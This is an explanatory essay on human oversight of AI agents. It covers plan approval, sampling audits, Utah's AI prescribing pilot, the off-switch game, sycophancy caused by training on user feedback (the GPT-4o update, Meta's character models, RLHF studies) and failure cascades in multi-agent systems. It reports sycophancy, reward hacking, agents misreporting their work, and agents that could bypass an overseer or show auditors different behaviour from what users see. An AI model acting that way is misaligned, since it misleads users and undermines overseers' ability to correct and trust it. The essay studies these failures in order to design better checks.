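In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a person should be able to delegate a limited task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while it works, and contest the result afterwards. Software can check every action against the limits of the task, but a person can't, so a designer has to decide at which of these stages human attention will help most, as well as how many prompts to send.

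People could approve plans instead of individual commands. A session needs far fewer plans than commands, and Claude Code users reject plans much more often than they reject individual prompts. But Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) suggests caution. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. When a judgement call came up, Claude Code had been randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the merits of the options can't explain the result.

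Such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily making mistakes. But a person who approves a plan may mostly be approving the agent's own preference. Drexler's proposal to have people choose among competing plans would help only if the agent presenting them didn't also recommend one. Plan approval also misses details that appear later. "Delete merged branches" may be sensible in a plan, but the pattern in the actual command may match other people's branches.

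A second option is to reserve approval prompts for actions that nobody can undo. In Turan's model, if a session has ten irreversible actions and the developer sees only those, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 never gets tired. This also puts the check where later review would be useless. However, such actions are hard to recognise. Deleting a branch is harmless if a copy exists, while a web request that leaks a password looks routine but can't be undone. It is often easier to make the action reversible, for example by having the software save a copy of every branch before deleting it, so that the developer doesn't have to decide under pressure.

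Developers can also let the agent run and interrupt it when they see something wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to do this more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

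That reading is plausible, but the data don't show that the new strategy is safer. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some beginners may not have found the setting to change it. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Interruptions often just correct the agent's approach, so a higher interruption rate doesn't mean that users stop more dangerous actions. Interrupting also works much better for slow mistakes, such as spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, than for instant ones.

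The last option is to check a sample of actions afterwards. Suppose a reviewer looks at 5% of completed actions and recognises half of the dangerous ones among them. Any single dangerous action has a 2.5% chance of being found, and only after the damage is done. But if the agent makes the same kind of mistake 100 times, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose repeated mistakes, though it gives little protection against a single disaster. The reviewer can also work when rested and take time to establish what happened, since no agent is waiting for an answer. These checks would supply some of the feedback that the system of Mou and colleagues needs.

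### Utah's prescribing pilot

These methods can also follow one another as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions after the system has made them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

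The physician thus starts by approving prescriptions before they are issued and ends by auditing them afterwards. This schedule uses the most physician attention at the beginning, when nobody knows how the system behaves with real patients, and avoids asking physicians to approve thousands of routine prescriptions. It also suits skin treatments, because the patient can usually switch to another if a physician finds a poor choice a few days later. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose, or for a coding agent with access to the only copy of a database.

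The strength of the evidence from the early stages depends on how carefully the physicians check for errors. If they find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, that limit would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. Physicians who see the system's proposal before forming their own view may well miss some, as the radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions. A stronger test would have physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's choice.

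If the weekly sample stays the same size while the number of patients grows, physicians will see a shrinking share of the prescriptions, and a rare error will take longer to find. Physicians also need a way to return to closer review when they find problems in the sample, or when the company changes the model and the first 500 patients are no longer good evidence of how it performs.

The state has kept some control over such changes. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company must follow its safety protocol, and any amendment to it requires the written approval and signatures of all parties. The agreement runs for twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the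 system's outputs cause, which gives the company a reason to find errors that the physicians' sample misses.

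## What happens when human satisfaction is used to steer a system?

The physicians in Utah's pilot judge whether a prescription was right. Most users of an AI system give a much vaguer signal, such as pressing a thumbs-up, coming back the next day or closing the window. Developers can collect millions of these signals at almost no cost, so they are tempted to use them to steer the system. The risk depends on whether the signal is used as a veto, evidence or a target.

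Suppose the developer in the branch example objects to the proposed deletion. If the objection is used as a *veto*, the gate blocks the command and nothing else changes. If it is used as *evidence*, the agent revises its estimate of what the developer wants and may conclude that "old branches" did not include other people's. If it is used as a *target*, the objection becomes part of a reward signal that trains the next model to do more of whatever avoids objections. That model could propose better deletions, or it could describe bad ones more reassuringly.

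A mistaken signal does the most damage when it is used as a training target, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that raises it only because the signal is wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score usually goes with real quality. Stronger training pushes the model towards unusual answers on which the score is less reliable, and superficial features such as length or flattery can then determine the score.

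### The off-switch game

Treating human responses as evidence can give a machine a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a simple model of a robot and a person. The robot aims to do what is valuable for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

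Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because they block the action when it would be bad for them.

Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 6(1 − ε) − 4ε = 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting only if ε is below 0.4. In general, if the gain and loss are equal and the robot is more likely to be right than wrong, waiting is better as long as the person errs less often than the robot would. A robot that is 95% sure should wait only for a person who errs less than 5% of the time.

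Real approvers may err mostly by approving too much. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If such a person never refused a good action, waiting for approval would still yield about 2.5, because someone who only approves too much cannot do worse than no approver. But if the person also refused more than about 9% of good actions, the robot would do better to act alone.

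Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps only because the person's decision depends on the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time, waiting would yield only 60% of 2, or 1.2, so the robot would have a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from the person.

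The result weakens when people are less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the advantage of waiting over the best alternative, assuming that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

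Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the chance that the person allows an action of a given value, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that chance rises with the value. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person's decision is sensitive to the action's value, and less reason when it strongly favours one option and expects the person to overrule it.

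In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced that value, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Making the robot as uncertain as possible is therefore not a solution.

Later work has tested how far the argument extends. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

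There are also serious objections. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in their model. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews two further problems. An agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying. An agent may also resist correction if its model is wrong, even when its designers followed the proposed method.

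These objections are good reasons not to let a veto depend on the agent's own calculation. In the example, the robot prefers to bypass the person once ε exceeds 0.4. A gate made of ordinary code would still hold the action back, whatever the agent concluded about the person's judgement.

The argument also assumes that the robot aims to maximize the action's value and treats approval as evidence of that value. An agent trained with approval itself as the reward has a different incentive, because it receives full reward for a harmful action that the person wrongly approves. In the off-switch game, that action has a payoff of −10.

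Rewards can also affect whether an agent asks at all. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to repeated decisions, in which an agent learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. If users' annoyance at questions lowered those rewards, the agent would presumably learn to ask less.

### How weights shift behaviour

Developers usually combine satisfaction with other scores, and the weights determine which answer scores highest. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A blunt answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal, which measures accuracy and usefulness, and 0.4 on how much users like it. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9.

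If liking has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the blunt answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The totals are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, so the flattering answer scores higher once liking has more than 37.5% of the weight.

| Weight on liking | Blunt answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

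The developer can cross this threshold without meaning to change the balance. Suppose the primary signal is worth 7 points and liking is worth 3, so liking has 30% of the weight. The developer then adds a second measure of satisfaction, worth 2 points, on which each answer gets the same score as it did for liking. Satisfaction now has 5 of 12 points, or about 42% of the weight, and the flattering answer gets the higher total even though the primary signal is still worth 7 points.

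### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

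OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has not published the weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings signal, so that signal probably contributed, but this is unproven.

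The company had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. Its standard behavioural tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old one. The small group seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

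OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease, and it launched the model because users had responded well to it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

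Users' thumbs ratings helped train the model, and the A/B test that supported the launch also measured them, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained towards more thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them. The training signal and the launch test shared a weakness, like two monitors that miss the same commands, so the good A/B result was poor evidence that the training had worked as intended.

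Because the testers' judgement did not depend on what users liked, their unease was more valuable than its vagueness suggested. OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to find out what they had noticed, although a company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off would release very little. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and an optional early-testing phase in which users could give direct feedback.

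### Meta's fifteen model generations

Meta has published a much more detailed account of steering by user behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta openly aimed to make these conversations more engaging, so user behaviour was part of the goal, not only a proxy for something else.

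It measured *engagement breadth*, the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and *engagement depth*, the average total engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the previous one in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The model also got better at following its instructions, with the share of responses that violated a character's description falling from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

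The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five things users might do after a response: continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a "love" emoji, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write feedback. Predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up were the most reliable and largely agreed with the annotators' preferences. But the researchers concluded that these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards because of four biases they had found.

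- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. The signal therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The signal therefore rewarded flattery, and Nie and colleagues compare this with the GPT-4o case.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between activities, such as romantic role play and making images. A model could predict ratings by recognising the activity instead of judging the response.
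- Ratings partly reflected the mood of earlier messages rather than the quality of the latest one.

The bias against clarifying questions matters most for oversight. A coding agent that asks "Do you also want to delete branches on the shared server?" gives the developer a chance to prevent an unwanted deletion. If developers rate only the finished job, training on their ratings could teach the agent to skip the question, which could weaken their veto even if nobody changes the approval gate.

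Training that relies too heavily on an imperfect reward can make a system less engaging, as happened with Version 12. On user traffic, Meta's reward model rated Version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on internal traffic it did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to *overfitting*, in which a model learns to score well on the reward model in ways that don't carry over to real conversations. They now aim for a new version to be rated higher around 60% of the time, and they treat a large gap between the results on user and internal traffic as a warning.

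Correcting the reward model may not be enough. In another experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model imitated and amplified the style of earlier messages.

After these problems, Meta limited its user signals to selecting training data. For each message, a chat model writes several candidate responses, and Meta adds the best one to the training set if its score is high enough. Predicted continuation and thumbs-ups help rank the candidates, but Meta does not use them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. This restriction is sensible because selection can only choose among responses that a model has already written. Selection still favours whatever users like, though, and small preferences may accumulate over many generations.

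Meta noticed the failure of version 12 because engagement fell. If the same overfitting had produced flattery that users enjoyed, the A/B test would probably have counted it as a success. The main response measures Nie and colleagues list include emoji use, preachy tone and unnecessary refusals, but not agreement with false claims. Their results are good evidence that careful use of feedback can produce a more engaging and obedient character, but they do not show whether it is also more honest.

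### When training on preferences amplifies sycophancy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the main model towards answers the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when this training makes a model more sycophantic. They study prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and ask how often the model endorses it.

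An idealised version of this training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the chances to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn one point more than corrections. With β = 1, the weight of agreement relative to correction grows 2.72 times, and agreement's share rises to about 40%. With β = 2, it rises to about 65%. If the model had originally agreed only 1% of the time, agreement's share with β = 1 would be less than 3%, so a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before this training is much safer.

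Agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. With light training (small β), this amounts to comparing their average rewards. With stronger training, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and 10% earn 3. Corrections earn more on average (0.5 compared with 0.3), and with β = 0.1 agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. With β = 1, it rises to about 31%. A developer who tested only light training on this reward would wrongly conclude that stronger training also reduces agreement.

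Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards back to the people who compare answers. If these raters favour agreement over correction, the reward model can learn to reward agreement for its own sake. A small majority for agreement doesn't always cause this, because a few comparisons in which nearly everyone prefers the correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it. This is plausible, but they have not tested it. Hiring independent raters would avoid the problem, although the raters may share common misconceptions with the user.

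They also tested the theory on questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When they generated several new answers to each of these questions and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common as the number of candidates grew, while on the remaining questions it became less common. This result also applies to Meta's selection of training data, where high-scoring candidates are picked in a similar way.

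The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The ideal penalty is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its original level, and is zero if agreement would not have risen without it. In the 20% example, the ideal penalty is one point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction produces the model closest to the result of ordinary training, among all models that are no more sycophantic than the original. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the model learned from feedback.

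Applying the correction requires knowing which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Both are hard to judge when a user only hints at a belief or an answer hedges, and a model could learn to exploit a faulty detector much as it exploits a faulty reward. A separate penalty for each prompt would also require too many resources, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all such prompts. They have not tested their minimal version in a full training run, though earlier work has reduced sycophancy with a penalty of this kind. Even if it works perfectly, the correction only prevents sycophancy from rising above the original model's level.

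### Experiments from late 2026

Most of the sycophancy may already be present before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models at each stage of training, measuring how often they abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinion, or protected a user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the scores just before and after preference training, where higher means more sycophantic.

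| Model | Abandoning correct answers | Agreeing with opinions | Protecting self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stages, in which models learn from large amounts of text and then from example conversations. For OLMo 3, a later stage that rewards answers a program can check raised agreement with opinions the most, by 11.7 points.

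This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out user feedback as a cause. Yang and colleagues studied three small models with published training recipes, whereas the GPT-4o update used ratings from a live product. They also note that larger models wrote many of the example conversations. Those models had gone through preference training, so they could have passed on sycophancy learned from human raters.

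Results also depend on the choice of measure. A model may change its answer because the user's claim strongly influenced it, or because it held the answer only weakly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers does not separate these causes, and that later training mainly affects how firmly a model holds its answer. This may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

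Agreeing with a user is sometimes appropriate, because the user is sometimes right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference was for appropriate agreement.

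The exceptions depended heavily on whose preferences the dataset recorded. When users made invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study diverse values. This fits the conjecture that people are poor judges of answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

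Feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight can introduce biases similar to those of human raters, although Shapira and colleagues suggest it could avoid them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had an AI model write grading instructions for each. For social harmony, the grader was instructed to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers then trained one small model with these instructions and another with instructions that favoured the opposite value.

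After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the desirable values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference is modest, and among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement while others reduced it. But the difference grew steadily during training, even though nobody had instructed the grader to reward sycophancy.

Information about the user had a larger effect without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were artificial, so real memory features may have a smaller effect. Still, the result suggests removing thumbs data from training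 wouldn't be enough to prevent sycophancy. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

A user can have a similar effect within a single conversation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that even a baseline assistant usually judged work more favourably after the user said they liked it. So a developer who asks an AI reviewer about a plan should probably not start by saying they like it.

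Averages can hide the most serious cases. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) simulated users who asked whether a delusional idea was true. To imitate what could happen if a company trained on user ratings, they rewarded sensible answers to sceptical users and agreement with trusting ones. Models learned to treat the two groups differently, so an auditor who asked sceptical questions would have seen a sensible assistant, while the trusting users, who most needed a correction, had their delusions confirmed.

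Biddulph and Carroll also tried improving the model's written instructions instead of retraining it. The improved instructions often described the unwanted strategy in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the behaviour. A person could therefore inspect and edit what the system had learned from feedback. However, improving the instructions did not always match the performance of full training. The experiment also covered only one main model in simple simulated settings.

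### The case for keeping user feedback

Developers should still consider what users like, because users see failures that no test anticipated. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it was watching when it recognised the GPT-4o problem within days of launch. Meta's models improved over many generations with help from user data. In the off-switch game, a robot that ignored the person's decision would lose useful information.

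The GPT-4o case suggests treating good and bad feedback differently. A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to pause a rollout and investigate, but a rise in thumbs-ups is a much weaker reason to approve one, particularly if training used the same signal. Before any rollback, someone has to read a sample of the conversations to find out what users are complaining about, because they may also dislike a model that has become more honest.

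System designers can also make the feedback more informative. The coding tool could wait a week before asking the developer to rate the clean-up, by which time a colleague would probably have noticed a missing branch. It could ask both whether the developer was pleased and whether the agent had stayed within the request. Fewer people would answer, and those who did might not be typical, but their answers would be better evidence of whether the deletion was right.

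The launch decision needs at least one test whose result doesn't depend on how much users like the system. For a chatbot, this could be a set of false claims that the model has to correct, including some from simulated users who clearly want it to agree. For the coding agent, it could be a set of ambiguous requests, scored by how often the agent asks before it deletes anything. A model that asks less often would then fail, even if users rated it higher.

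## What happens to the remaining checks when one part fails?

If a classifier fails, the person who reviews commands after it may catch fewer dangerous ones than before, because the checks in a split system affect one another. The approver may know only what the failing agent reports, and every later component may already have started from an early mistake. People also watch less closely when they know that another check exists, and they lose skills they no longer use.

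### An approver who has only the agent's account

When a coding agent asks to delete "14 merged branches", the developer approving the request usually relies on the agent for both the number and the claim that the branches are merged. If the agent misread the list, its request will contain the same mistake, so the developer's check fails too, even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how agents' accounts of their own work go wrong. Agents sometimes misstate what a tool returned, give reasons that did not drive their actions, or hide failures in their reports. Experienced developers often make this worse by assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan.

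Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input, partly for this reason. The classifier did worse on the real cases of overstepping when Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results. But with the narrower input, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it made up.

A human approver could also use evidence that the agent did not write, such as a record of who last changed each branch. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing agents' summaries with raw logs of their actions. This would expose a misleading account, but only after the branches had been deleted.

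### Errors that pass down a chain

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes an invented manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent orders materials to match, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. By the time the managers notice the error, the company has committed millions.

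Every agent after the first does its job correctly with the information it receives. The planning agent receives the forecast and a confirmation that materials are on the way. Both come from the same misread chart, though they seem to give the agent two reasons to trust the number. A person approving the factory schedule at that point would see several components in agreement and little sign of the original mistake.

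An agent can also pass on permission that the user never gave. In Claude Code, the main agent can delegate work to subagents, which receive its instructions in place of the user's message. Suppose the main agent misreads "clean up old branches" and tells a subagent to delete everything on the shared server. A classifier that monitored only the subagent would detect only an agent following an explicit instruction. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. The classifier runs again when the subagent returns its results, but by then it can only attach a warning.

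Reid and colleagues identify six ways in which groups of agents fail. The last column of the table applies each of them to oversight.

| Failure mode | What happens | Possible effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error becomes another's input | A monitor judges an action from a false premise |
| Communication failure | Agents lose or misread information they pass on | The approver never learns that a result was uncertain |
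| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | An extra monitor misses the same command |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | Reviewers agree although none had good evidence |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or will do | Each component acts as if another had checked |
| Mixed motives | Agents with different goals work against each other | An executor gets around an approval limit |

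Conformity bias needs a different remedy from the shared errors of similar models, though the two are easy to confuse. Similar models can make the same mistake without any contact, so the designer has to change the models or their evidence. Conformity arises when agents see one another's answers. Reid and colleagues note that it can affect a vote if the voters can see earlier votes, so the designer can address it by hiding those votes, which takes almost no effort.

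These examples are invented, and the 2025 report does not estimate how often each failure happens. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counted failures in real transcripts and introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which distinguishes 14 kinds. A little over 40% of the failures came from the design of the system, for example when an agent departed from its role or did not recognise that the task was finished. About a third arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or ignored what another had told it.

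The rest, a little over a fifth, were failures of checking, in which agents stopped too early, skipped verification or did it badly. One system produced a chess program that passed its review but did not follow the rules of chess. Checking probably matters more than this share suggests, because a good final check could also have caught many of the other failures. The percentages come from particular research systems running on older, weaker models, so they are a poor guide to how often a current product will fail.

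Chains can also extend beyond the organisation that started them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) sorts deployments by who can govern them. A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop all of them. On a platform that several companies share under agreed rules, each company controls only its own agents. The open internet has no central authority, so a company may have no way to correct an error once a stranger's agent has acted on it. The paper also warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

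### Relying on another check

Scott Sagan asked in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) why adding guards might make a nuclear site less secure. His first answer was that an extra safeguard can introduce a new fault, since any new guard could be an insider threat. The same applies to approvers. If any one of ten people can approve a command, and each account has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 10%. Requiring all ten approvals stops a single compromised account from approving a command alone, but it also makes each person more tempted to leave the checking to the others.

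Sagan called this second problem *social shirking*. In the inspection experiments described earlier, people sometimes checked less when they had a partner. The effect is hard to notice as long as everything works. Suppose a classifier stops 90 of 100 dangerous commands, and a careful developer would stop half of the remaining 10. Together they stop 95. If the developer relaxes and stops only a tenth of the commands that get through, the total falls only to 91. But if the classifier then fails and all 100 commands reach the developer, the relaxed developer stops 10 instead of 50.

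His third concern was *overcompensation*, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. Companies do give agents more freedom once a classifier is in place. Anthropic advertises auto mode as a way to let agents work for longer without interruption, and reports that the robotics company Nuro uses it for research agents that run overnight. If a classifier stops 89% of dangerous commands, a company that runs about nine times as many actions would let through as many dangerous ones as it did without the classifier. The extra work may well be worth that risk, but the classifier would no longer be reducing the number of dangerous commands that get through.

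Auto mode also shows how adding one check can weaken another. According to Anthropic, it nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although the agent still asks when the user's request depends on it. If the agent no longer asks about the shared server, a miss by the classifier matters more.

Under Sagan's argument, a second check is still useful if it works without the first and people don't change their behaviour too much because of it. It helps to measure how much the developer catches with the classifier switched off, since that can fall while the combined catch rate stays high.

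### Skills that fade without use

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial control. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is usually the hardest part of the job, because something unusual has gone wrong and the operator has had little recent practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, which their successors would not have done.

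Many developers who now supervise coding agents learned to manage branches by typing the commands themselves. Someone who has always left this to an agent may not see what is wrong with a deletion command, even when well rested and reading carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents can weaken the abilities that oversight requires. They cite research on lost skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, developers' own reports of finding it hard to stay engaged, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The argument is plausible, but writing essays is very different from approving commands, and their position paper contains no measurements of approvers before and after months of work with agents. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers isn't evidence of skill loss either, because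 it happened within single sessions.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they reply, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of an unfolding plan. This makes agents harder to oversee, but practice may still help, and they themselves recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. A software team could, for example, clean up some branches manually each month. The team would lose some of the time that the agent saves but be better prepared for a day when the agent or classifier fails.

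Weak approvals could also damage the next model. If a company counts approvals as evidence of success, training may favour confident summaries and simple plans that tired people approve quickly. Mitchell and colleagues write that the person becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a product. They advise comparing approvals with an independent measure of how well people are checking before using the approvals in training.

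### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a human backup can be mostly nominal. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

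The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It did not identify a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before emergency action, so the operator's alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator had been looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

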